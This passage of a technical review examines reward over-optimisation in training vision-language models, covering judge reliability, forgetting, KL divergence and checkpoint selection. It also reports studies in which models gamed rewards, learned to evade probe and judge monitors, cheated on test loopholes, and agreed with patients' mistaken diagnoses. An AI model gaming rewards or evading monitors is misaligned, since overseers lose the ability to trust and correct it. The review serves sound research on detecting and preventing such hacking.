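General-purpose models used as judges have a similar weakness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. The judges in the study favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. One judge preferred an answer that invented the name of a park, although the same model, when asked directly, recognised that the image didn't show the name. Accuracy improved by up to 9.8% when the judge first corrected the candidate answers against the image and then compared them with the corrected version.

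Newer judges may also be unreliable. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 on figurative and literal sentences. Adding a picture that matched the intended meaning changed some verdicts, but for six of the judges, fewer than 40% of those changes moved towards the picture's meaning.

A judge model trained by reinforcement learning can also over-optimise its reward. *IE-Critic-R1* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for matching human ratings of edited images. When the model was trained without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, it learned to write a short, fixed and useless explanation before each score. Its agreement with people was 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the version that started with SFT.

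A reward can also check whether a model uses images, without needing a judge. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on video questions and penalised correct answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. Without the penalty, the model kept its answer on 91% of test questions after shuffling. This fell to 67% with a penalty of 1 and 48% with a penalty of 2.

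Accuracy fell as well, from 82% to 61% and then 55%. Xu interprets this as the loss of accuracy that had come from guessing, but the reward could also explain it. Before the penalty, a correct answer in the right format earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.1. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer that doesn't depend on the order of the frames earns 0, so the model earns more by answering wrongly. Some questions, such as what colour a car is, don't depend on frame order, so even a model that answered them from the video would lose reward.

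## Is the lost ability due to the metric or to ordinary forgetting?

Suppose a model scores lower on a reading test after training with IoU as the reward. The *reward* explanation is that IoU favoured behaviour that makes the model worse at reading. The *forgetting* explanation is that any training on thousands of box prompts would have lowered the score, whatever the reward. The *format* explanation is that the model reads as well as before but gives answers in a format the grading program doesn't recognise.

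| Explanation | Same data, different reward | Same model, different answer format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | The loss shrinks | The loss remains |
| Forgetting | The loss stays about the same | The loss remains |
| Format | The loss may change | The loss disappears |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a reward that penalises short replies may teach a model a format that another benchmark's grader can't parse.

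### Imitation forgets more

Forgetting is easiest to measure when a model learns several tasks in a row. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about synthetic scenes, then on science questions, then on questions about text in photographs. Their forgetting score is the average difference between final accuracy on each task and the best accuracy during the sequence. It was −0.4 for GRPO and −4.4 for SFT. The last task can't lower the score because no other task follows it, so the SFT score means an average loss of 6.6 points on the other two. Mixing old examples into SFT improved the score only to −2.8.

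That score covers only what the model learned during the experiment. To check abilities from before the experiment, Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven tasks and then gave it general tests, using a prompt to reason before answering.

| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU (many subjects) | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (text only) | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 |
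| POPE (is an object present?) | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 |

The comparison between SFT and GRPO isn't quite even, because SFT used a learning rate ten times higher. SFT also learned some tasks much better, reaching 62.2% on questions about pathology images, against 41.3% for GRPO. Some of GRPO's stability may therefore come from learning less. All the results are from single runs.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that most of these tasks are years older than the model, which may have seen similar data and so retain the tasks easily. They built a sequence of five tasks, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts, from datasets released between May and October 2025. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

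| Qwen3-VL model | Training | Right after learning each task | At the end | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| 4 billion | GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 8 billion | SFT | 62.6% | 42.6% | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 66.1% | 56.6% | 9.5 |

GRPO forgot about half as much as SFT, which is still a lot.

To reduce the loss of earlier skills, Luo and colleagues find the parameters that moved most during each task and penalise moving them again during later tasks. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model lost only 2.4 points on its earlier skills, compared with 14.1 with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and it learned the new tasks equally well with both. Both methods used the same data and rewards, so the model didn't have to lose its earlier skills to earn those rewards. This result fits ordinary forgetting better than a harmful reward.

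In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared methods on a single task, captioning photographs. Plain GRPO barely learned it because a strict judge rejected nearly every caption the model generated. When all five sampled captions fail, S-GRPO replaces one with the reference caption, which then gets an advantage of +2, while the other four get −0.5 each.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | CIDEr (×100) | MME (general perception) | MMMU |
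| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.6 | 2,333 | 51.2% |
| SFT | 101.7 | 735 | 42.4% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 76.5 | 1,934 | 49.7% |
| GRPO | 27.0 | 2,302 | 52.2% |
| S-GRPO | 101.1 | 2,301 | 52.1% |

SFT and S-GRPO reached nearly the same caption score with the same narrow data, but only SFT lost general ability. So narrow data doesn't always cause a large loss.

### Staying close to the base model

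The leading explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just generated. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from the base model, measured by KL divergence on prompts from the new task. They trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and measured how much it forgot of an earlier task, classifying pictures of clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while no measure of how much the network's weights had changed explained more than 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

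In the digit task, any even digit counts as correct for an image of a 4. Suppose the base model answers 4 in 50% of cases, 6 in 19%, 0 in 1% and 9 in 30%. Reinforcement learning can eliminate the 9s and keep the relative odds of the even digits unchanged, which gives a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. SFT on examples that always answer 0 would also achieve a perfect score, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy nearest the starting point.

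A model fine-tuned with SFT on the correct labels closest to the base model's outputs forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The protection therefore comes from staying close to the base model, which reinforcement learning usually does but doesn't guarantee. A reward that is highest for answers the base model would rarely give might pull the model further away and cause more forgetting. If so, the reward and forgetting explanations overlap.

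Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the benefit of on-policy data in text-only models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions. SFT on a larger model's answers raised the score on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered the average score on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score on the questions by 14.6 points with no average drop on the other tasks. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, also caused no drop, so GRPO's way of computing advantages isn't what prevents forgetting.

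SFT also caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, before training, didn't give this protection.

Chen and colleagues are less convinced that KL divergence fully explains forgetting, because the two were not always linked in their experiments. KL divergence from the base model is a useful warning sign, but two models with the same divergence may have forgotten different amounts.

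### What the KL penalty protects

The measured effects of a KL penalty on forgetting are mixed, although the penalty should reduce forgetting if distance predicts it. Each cell below gives the result without the penalty, then with it.

| Experiment | New tasks | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lai, 7 billion | 59.5 → 60.0 | POPE with reasoning: 74.2 → 88.5 |
| Luo, 4 billion | 59.3 → 58.7 | All five tasks at the end: 48.5 → 52.2 |
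| Luo, 2 billion | 55.9 → 48.8 | All five tasks at the end: 44.3 → 42.3 |
| Phan, 7 billion, with replay | MathVerse: 36.1 → 34.0 | LISA: 65.2 → 65.1 |

(The first cell is average accuracy on all seven tasks at the end of the sequence, so it already includes some forgetting.)

Chen and colleagues also found little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Phan and colleagues' comparison is a weak test of retention because replaying box-drawing examples had already prevented the loss of grounding.

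Luo and colleagues' results show less forgetting with the penalty, although they conclude that it only slows learning. The drop in performance between learning a task and the end of the sequence shrank from 10.9 to 6.5 points in the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the smaller one. But the smaller model learned so much less with the penalty that it still finished behind the same model trained without it.

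They do have a good explanation for why the penalty is unreliable. Training software computes it on the current prompts, so a model learning to draw boxes pays for changing how it draws boxes. It pays nothing directly for changing how it reads a receipt. Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee that uses the divergence on the *old* task instead:

$$|\text{change in old reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

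*B* is the range of the reward, *H* is the maximum reply length in tokens, and the last term is the average divergence per token on old prompts. For a reward between 0 and 1 and replies of up to 200 tokens, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires an average divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. That is too strict to be a practical limit, but the formula does show that divergence should be measured on old prompts.

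### One model, two POPE scores

The run without a KL penalty in Lai and colleagues' experiment produced a result that a single benchmark score would have hidden.

| POPE prompt | Before training | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason first | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| Answer directly | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

Training appears to have badly damaged the model's ability to tell which objects are in a picture when the model is tested with reasoning, but to have improved that ability when it is tested on direct answers. Both tests use the same trained model, so the information needed to answer correctly must still be available to it. The failure happens somewhere between looking at the image and producing a graded answer.

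Lai and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucination during reasoning. That is plausible, but the reasoning prompt also required the final answer to be in a special box. If 14% of replies had no readable answer and the rest were as accurate as before, the score would fall from 86.6 to about 74 without any new hallucination. Counting the unreadable replies would show how much of the drop came from formatting, but the paper doesn't give that count.

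The remedy depends on the cause. If the model's reasoning leads it to report objects that aren't in the image, users who rely on that reasoning will get wrong answers, and developers may need to change the training or turn the reasoning off. If the grader fails to extract the answer from the model's output, developers should fix the grader, or teach the model the expected format if other software depends on it.

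Training with ReMax, another reinforcement-learning algorithm in the study, produced a similar split on MMLU-Pro. The model's score fell from 47.5 to 35.4 with reasoning but rose from 40.0 to 41.0 without it. The POPE result could still be a fluke of one run, particularly since training without the penalty was unstable and had to be restarted from earlier checkpoints several times.

### Impossible scores and shifting baselines

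Some benchmark scores are too low to reflect ability, such as Vision-R1's zero on the multiple-choice test AI2D in the evaluation by Phan and colleagues. The same model scored 69.5 on MMBench, which is also multiple-choice, and 61.8 on MathVista, so the grader almost certainly failed to parse its AI2D answers, possibly because the evaluation prompts specified particular tags around the answer, which a model trained on another format might omit. Regrading the saved replies by hand would show whether the zero is a grading error.

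A score of zero is easy to notice. But if the grader marks a third of the correct answers wrong, a model with 75% accuracy scores 50%, which looks like an ordinary decline.

The MME score of 735 after SFT on captions is suspicious for the same reason. MME asks yes-or-no questions in pairs, and random guessing would score about 1,050 out of 2,800. A model that can no longer use the image should still score about that much. Most likely, the model often wrote a caption instead of answering "yes" or "no". Yan and colleagues describe the drop as catastrophic forgetting and don't report checking the answer format. After SFT on geometry questions, with the same model and method, the MME score was 2,172. The MMMU losses are smaller and harder to attribute to answer format, so some of the forgetting may well be real.

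Errors of this kind also affect scores from before training, creating false gains. In Phan and colleagues' tests, an untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6.2% on ScienceQA, again far below guessing. Training with replay raised its score to 64.9%, and most of that 59-point gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form. A baseline that is too low can also hide a loss. On AI2D, Phan and colleagues scored the 7-billion-parameter model at 67.6% before training and 75.0% after reasoning training. In *iVGR*, the same untrained model scored 83.6%. The two evaluations aren't directly comparable, but if the higher figure is closer to the model's real ability, reasoning training may not have improved it at all.

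In experiments by Luo and colleagues, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on POPE after GRPO, 83.7 and 84.5. The smaller model had apparently fallen from 87.2 and the larger one risen from 76.7. It would be odd for the larger untrained model to be 10 points worse at spotting objects, so its baseline may be wrong, and training may have lowered its score rather than raised it. Luo and colleagues also list two sets of scores for each untrained model, apparently one for the SFT prompt and one for the reinforcement-learning prompt. On navigation, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.0% in one set and 25.6% in the other.

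Luo and colleagues' reward may also have caused a format problem, since it deducted 0.5 for any reply under 20 words. After GRPO, the larger model fell from 68.2 to 43.3 on DocVQA, where the correct answer is usually a few words copied from a document. Long replies could explain part of that drop but not all of it, because the model trained with their own method had the same reward and scored 62.5.

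This problem also affects text models. Phan and colleagues cite several critiques of reinforcement-learning results for these models, including *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025). They report that recent studies have found many trained models do worse than their own base models in standardised tests.

Even when a model really fails a task, it may still have the ability. Chen and colleagues cite work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back skills that a model seemed to have forgotten. If a few dozen reading examples restore a reading score that originally took millions of examples to reach, the model had mostly stopped using the skill.

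### An experiment that would separate them

An experiment that changed only the reward would settle the question. Researchers could train the same base model on the same screenshots and prompts, several times with an IoU reward and several times with a reward for clicking inside the target. The model would write boxes in both cases, so both groups would practise the same kind of answer. Researchers would then test the models on reading, counting and description, which would be left out of training.

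The researchers would save each model at regular intervals and measure its KL divergence from the base model on a fixed set of training prompts. They could then compare versions at equal divergence. Suppose the base model scores 80% on reading. If the models trained with IoU and with the click reward both score 74% at the same divergence, the likely cause is forgetting. If the IoU model scores 74% and the click model 79%, IoU is causing harm beyond what the divergence explains. The researchers would also need to compare the models at equal numbers of training steps, because matching by divergence would hide the damage from a reward that moves the model away from the base faster.

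Researchers would run every test, including those of the base model, with at least two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for reasoning. A person or a lenient judge would also grade a sample of the replies by meaning, and the researchers would report how many replies the usual grader couldn't parse. If a loss disappeared under lenient grading, it would have come from the format of the replies.

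Several studies have done part of this. Shen and colleagues changed only the reward, by adding a length penalty to mAP, and the 9-point difference on COCO is good evidence that a reward can do damage by itself. But the damage was to detection, the task they trained on, and they didn't match the models by distance. Yao and colleagues also compared rewards on the same requests, but they didn't test unrelated abilities either. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models by distance and tested unrelated abilities, but they varied the training method and kept the reward fixed. Lai and colleagues tested in two formats but didn't compare two rewards.

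The evidence that the metric caused the loss is strongest for the task it scores. For abilities outside that task, such as the verbs that video models seemed to lose or the grounding that declined after reasoning training, forgetting and format are still possible explanations. The format check is by far the easiest part of the experiment because it needs only the saved models and a second prompt, with no new training.

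## Which signals during training show that a metric is being over-optimised?

The most direct signal of over-optimisation is a proxy that keeps rising during training while a gold measure, plotted on the same chart, levels off or falls. Both should score the same answers to held-out prompts, so that a gap can't arise because one set of prompts is harder.

The gold measure can miss over-optimisation if it shares the proxy's weaknesses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a language-model judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a planted bias, such as self-praise. They logged the judge's score without the bonus as their gold measure. The model trained to praise itself scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained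 without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark that another language model judges, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that this judge also gives higher scores for the habits the model had picked up.

A gold measure can also hide a collapse if it scores missing answers as zero. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded a model for sounding like a lawyer and logged a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On their test questions, the model went from 50.0% right and 40.0% wrong to 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong. The average true reward fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, although the model had become nearly useless because it left most questions unanswered. A separate curve for the share of questions answered would have made the collapse obvious.

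### Rolling correlation and calibrated gap

Sahoo and Shenk define two measures of how far the curves have separated. The *rolling correlation* is the correlation between proxy and true reward over the most recent readings. It is near 1 when they rise and fall together and near −1 when they move in opposite directions. The *calibrated gap*, which they call the regret gap, compares the gains since the start of training:

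$$\text{gap}_t = (P_t - P_0) - \alpha\,(T_t - T_0), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{Cov}(P,T)}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

*P* is the smoothed proxy and *T* is the smoothed true reward. The constant α is how much the proxy typically rises for each unit of true reward. Sahoo and Shenk estimate α from the first 10% of training, assuming the proxy can still be trusted during that period.

In the made-up run below, the correlation covers the last four readings, and α, estimated from the first four, is 2.38.

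| Reading | Proxy | True reward | Rolling correlation | Calibrated gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 | | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.47 | −0.54 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.43 | −0.99 | 0.38 |

The true reward peaks at reading 4 and then falls. The gap shows the fall sooner than the correlation, which is still high at reading 5 because most of its window came before the fall.

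The correlation is also unreliable once both curves are flat. It ignores the size of the movements, so on a plateau it reflects noise. With four readings of each curve, if the noise is unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A longer window makes the correlation steadier but slower to react.

Sahoo and Shenk calculated their correlation over a window of 128 answers, which is only four training steps, so it mostly measures whether the answers that score well on the proxy at that point are also correct. The correlation stayed near 0 throughout and ended at −0.020. This is good evidence that the proxy is bad, but it doesn't help to identify when the damage began.

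The calibrated gap ended at 1.097, but this is hard to interpret because over-optimisation may have started during calibration. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. If the true reward falls while the proxy rises during calibration, α is negative, and later falls in the true reward shrink the gap instead of widening it. For example, with an α of −1, a proxy gain of 1 and a true loss of 0.3 give a gap of 0.7, whereas the gap would be 1 if the true reward hadn't changed. It would be safer to estimate α from an earlier run that people had checked.

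### Signals that cost almost nothing

A gold measure is impractical to apply to every answer, but the training program can log several other signals without extra work. The first is a separate curve for each part of the reward. If the total rises from 1.20 to 1.50 while the format reward goes from 0.70 to 0.98 and IoU from 0.50 to 0.52, nearly all of the gain comes from formatting. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for the format of its answers to chart questions, reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy 1.1-fold. Separate curves can't reveal a flaw within a single component, such as IoU's tolerance of wide boxes.

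Reply length is a good warning sign when a reward favours long or short text, as the lawyerly reward did. The share of replies that reach the length limit is also useful. Length can also change for good reasons, such as when a model learns to reason before answering. Length is almost useless for bounding boxes, because four coordinates take up about the same space whether the box is right or wrong.

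For boxes, size is the obvious substitute. Researchers don't seem to have tested it as a warning sign, but Zhou and colleagues' boxes grew under an IoU reward and shrank under a hit reward, so it should work for that failure. The program would divide the area of each predicted box by the area of the correct one and plot the median, separately for small and large objects. By the earlier calculation, imprecise edges alone justify an area only 4% to 25% too large, so a median ratio of 2 would suggest that the model is covering several candidates at once. Comparing the number of predicted boxes per image with the number of true objects would catch padded lists like those from Shen and colleagues' detector. Neither measure would show whether the model had got worse at reading.

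A fall in the diversity of answers can mean that a model has settled on a template. Yao and colleagues, for example, track the share of replies that are refusals and the share that are refusals of at most 20 tokens. Repetition across different prompts is more suspicious than repetition on the same prompt, since a model that has learned the right answer to a prompt will also repeat it. In Sahoo and Shenk's audit of 84 held-out replies, a program found 12 case names, 5 of which were "Boxx v. Long".

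The KL divergence from the reference model is another signal that takes no extra work to collect but, like the KL penalty, it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Raising the rate of needless refusals from 50% to 95% gives the same divergence, about 0.49, as raising the use of "sofa" instead of "couch" from 50% to 95%. A small value isn't necessarily safe either. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, accuracy fell by 17 points while the logged KL rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007. If the logged value is an average per token, as is common, 0.007 adds up to only about 1 over a reply of 140 tokens. KL is more useful as the horizontal axis of the chart, where it makes runs that learn at different speeds easier to compare.

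Combining easily computed signals into one score doesn't necessarily help detect over-optimisation. Sahoo and Shenk built a score for how lawyerly a reply looks, but it depended mostly on length, which already raised the reward. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and by then was almost the same for right and wrong answers. They conclude that a diagnostic must not use the same features as the proxy.

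### Signals from inside a model

Some detectors use a network's internal representations instead of its text. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping only what helps to predict human preferences. If each list is treated as a point in space, over-optimised answers tend to lie far from the answers that the model being trained gave before reinforcement learning. The Cluster Separation Index measures this separation.

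1. Group the trained model's answers into clusters and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest answer from the SFT model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If 20 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 6 = 160. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With *InfoRM*'s own reward, it stayed much lower.

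The index has no natural cut-off, so *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a statistical test. The test computes each answer's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the answer is given how widely the SFT answers spread in each direction. It flags an answer if the probability of a distance at least that large is below a threshold such as 1%. The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. If the SFT answers follow a normal distribution, a 1% threshold should flag about 1% of answers before reinforcement learning changes the model, which gives developers a baseline. The researchers found the outlier pattern across 4 language models and 15 datasets.

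Both methods need this kind of reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's space are only weakly related to over-optimisation. A developer who trains on IoU has no reward model and would have to build one just for monitoring. An outlier can also be a new kind of good answer, and a box that is slightly too wide may not be an outlier.

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a sharp drop in activity in the final layer of the model being trained, a signal that takes fewer resources to measure. The drop is supposed to indicate that the model has begun to ignore the prompt and follow a template instead. This would be useful for detecting when a multimodal model stops using the image, but the survey's evidence comes from text.

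A small detector can also learn from labelled examples. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network on records of coding agents at work. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest records, it caught 83% of the hacks, and it cost roughly a ten-thousandth as much as using a large language model as judge. But if 1% of answers are hacks, only about one flagged answer in seven is a real hack. The overall flag rate is more informative than any single flag, because it would rise from about 6% to 13% if hacks went from 1% to 10% of answers.

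The detector relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hack above a random honest record, was 0.947 with the reasoning and 0.621 without. A second detector, trained without reasoning from the start, reached 0.763. Such a detector would have very little to analyse if a model replied only with coordinates.

### Disagreement among reward models

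If several reward models score the same answer very differently, at least some of them must be wrong. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the usual measure of this disagreement, the variance of the scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.107, compared with 0 when all three are equal. Developers can plot the average variance or deduct it from the reward. The main drawback is that all the reward models must be held in memory during training.

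*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble of reward models almost always beat a single one. In best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of many answers, using either the ensemble's lowest score or its mean score minus a variance penalty prevented any visible over-optimisation. With PPO, both methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

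Their weakness is that reward models often make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when *J* judges' errors have equal variance σ² and an average correlation ρ:

$$\text{disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho), \qquad \text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

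For five judges and σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

As the judges' errors become more alike, the judges disagree less and their average score becomes less reliable, so low disagreement can accompany a large error. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough to detect the shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.3, the scores are the same as if the answer were 0.3 better and the judges were right. Detecting the error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. The same limit applies when several overlap metrics all use the same annotator's bounding box.

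### When the monitor becomes a target

The main objection to all these signals is that Goodhart's law applies to them too. If developers deduct reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with a loophole in the tests, ten times per setting, and penalised answers that a monitor flagged as cheating. The monitor was either a probe, a small classifier run on the model's internal activity, or a large language model acting as judge. The monitors were accurate before training, but most runs still ended in cheating because the models learned answers that the monitors misclassified.

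A monitor's accuracy may matter less than whether its errors follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors give the model no pattern to learn. Wong and colleagues estimate that, with the 90% monitor, cheating received an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25.

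A different judge can still share the training judge's errors. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Stronger judges were more robust. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for models trained with the standard judge.

How training uses a monitor's output also matters. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating, but with probes they also led to more evasion. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them stopped models from shifting their internal activity to avoid a probe, although some still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Discarding brought no benefit with judges. Easier training problems reduced cheating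 even without a monitor, because honest answers earned reward more often. Without a monitor, 100% of runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

In a second environment, the reward favoured agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses. Combining these changes cut such agreement by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without this flaw in the reward. But no method in the study eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

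Another option is to keep the monitor out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that stopping signals also come under optimisation pressure. That pressure is much weaker, because the monitor affects one choice among perhaps 30 saved versions instead of every update. But it builds up if developers repeatedly change the settings and rerun training until the monitor no longer flags a problem, so it helps to keep at least one measure out of those decisions.

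### How often to measure

Wang, Hao and colleagues provide the best evidence on timing because they knew which bias they had planted. They counted hacking as starting when both the gap between proxy and gold and the share of high-scoring answers that used the trick, after smoothing, had passed a threshold. Hacking took hold in six runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. In five of them, the trick's prevalence then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Checking every 100 steps could therefore miss most of the change, while checking every 20 steps would detect it as it happened.

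On each of the two datasets, hacking began earlier when the trick was more strongly associated with successful answers early in training. The researchers measured this association by calculating how much more common each trick was among successful answers than among unsuccessful ones in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. There were only three runs per dataset, but the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to check box size often if oversized boxes already earn more reward than tight ones early in training.

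It also helps to compare distant points in training. Two monitors that judged each step by itself missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An AI agent that compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis and then narrowed down when the hacking began detected it in all six. Its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because the hacking began gradually in one run. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

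### Choosing a checkpoint

Frequent measurement can make the best checkpoint (saved version) look better than it is, because its top gold score is partly due to luck. Suppose a gold test has 400 questions and the model gets about half of them right, so each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it is. Afrin and Shihab's general bound for picking the best of *K* noisy scores gives a maximum overestimate of 6.5 points here. The real overestimate is usually smaller, because checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. Using four times as many questions would halve the overestimate.

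The usual solution is to split the gold data, using one part to choose the checkpoint and the other to report its score. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this by fixing every choice before testing it on independent data. It also considers a label-free method that picks a checkpoint by how well its answers agree with those of the other checkpoints. This is risky in an over-optimised run because most of the later checkpoints may share the same flaw.

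*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses no gold data. It ranks checkpoints by their training reward on the questions the model is most uncertain about, and on mathematics this matched or beat selection with validation data. A mathematics reward usually checks whether the answer is right, so a high reward on hard questions is a good sign. With an IoU reward, the uncertain cases include screenshots with two plausible buttons, where a wide box earns the most reward. The method could therefore select a checkpoint that developers should avoid because it has learned to draw wide boxes.

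## Which tests of a finished model reveal the damage before release?

Once developers have chosen a checkpoint, they can use slower tests than they ran during training. Each test compares the finished model with the base model on the same items.

| Test | Damage it can reveal | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image removal | Answers that come from the text instead of the picture | One extra run of each benchmark |
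| Training without images | Gains that owe nothing to the pictures | A second training run |
| Paired images | Loss of the ability to find and read a detail | Building the pairs, then two answers per question |
| Capability battery | Loss of abilities the reward never measured | Often thousands of items per ability |
| Other metrics for the same task | Oversized boxes, padded lists | Almost nothing, since saved answers can be rescored |
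| Misleading or altered inputs | Reliance on text, reasoning that contradicts the answer | A few extra runs and a judge model |
| Human review | Failures nobody thought to test for | Hours of people's time |

The studies behind these tests compared benchmark results with each other. None followed a model after release, so they don't establish that a bad result predicts failures in use.

### Removing the image

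A developer can run a benchmark once with the images and once without them, either deleting each image or replacing it with a grey rectangle. Ye and colleagues found that models sometimes refused to answer when the image was missing, but gave a default answer, such as 0 for every coordinate, when they saw a grey rectangle. A default answer can be right by accident, and their untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 8% this way on one set of plots. The developer should therefore use the same method for the untrained and fine-tuned models.

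Guessing also earns marks on multiple-choice questions, so Ye and colleagues subtract the score expected from chance:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here *a* is accuracy and *c* is the chance level, which is 1 divided by the number of options (0 for questions without options), averaged over all questions. Retention is 0 if the model only matches chance without the image, and 1 if the image makes no difference. The results below are for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model with the images deleted.

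| Benchmark (multiple choice) | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

Without images, the model scored 13 points above chance on MathVerse but only 3 points above chance on BLINK, even though the raw ratio makes the two benchmarks look equally easy to answer blind. A higher score on MathVerse is therefore weaker evidence than a higher score on BLINK that a model's visual perception has improved.

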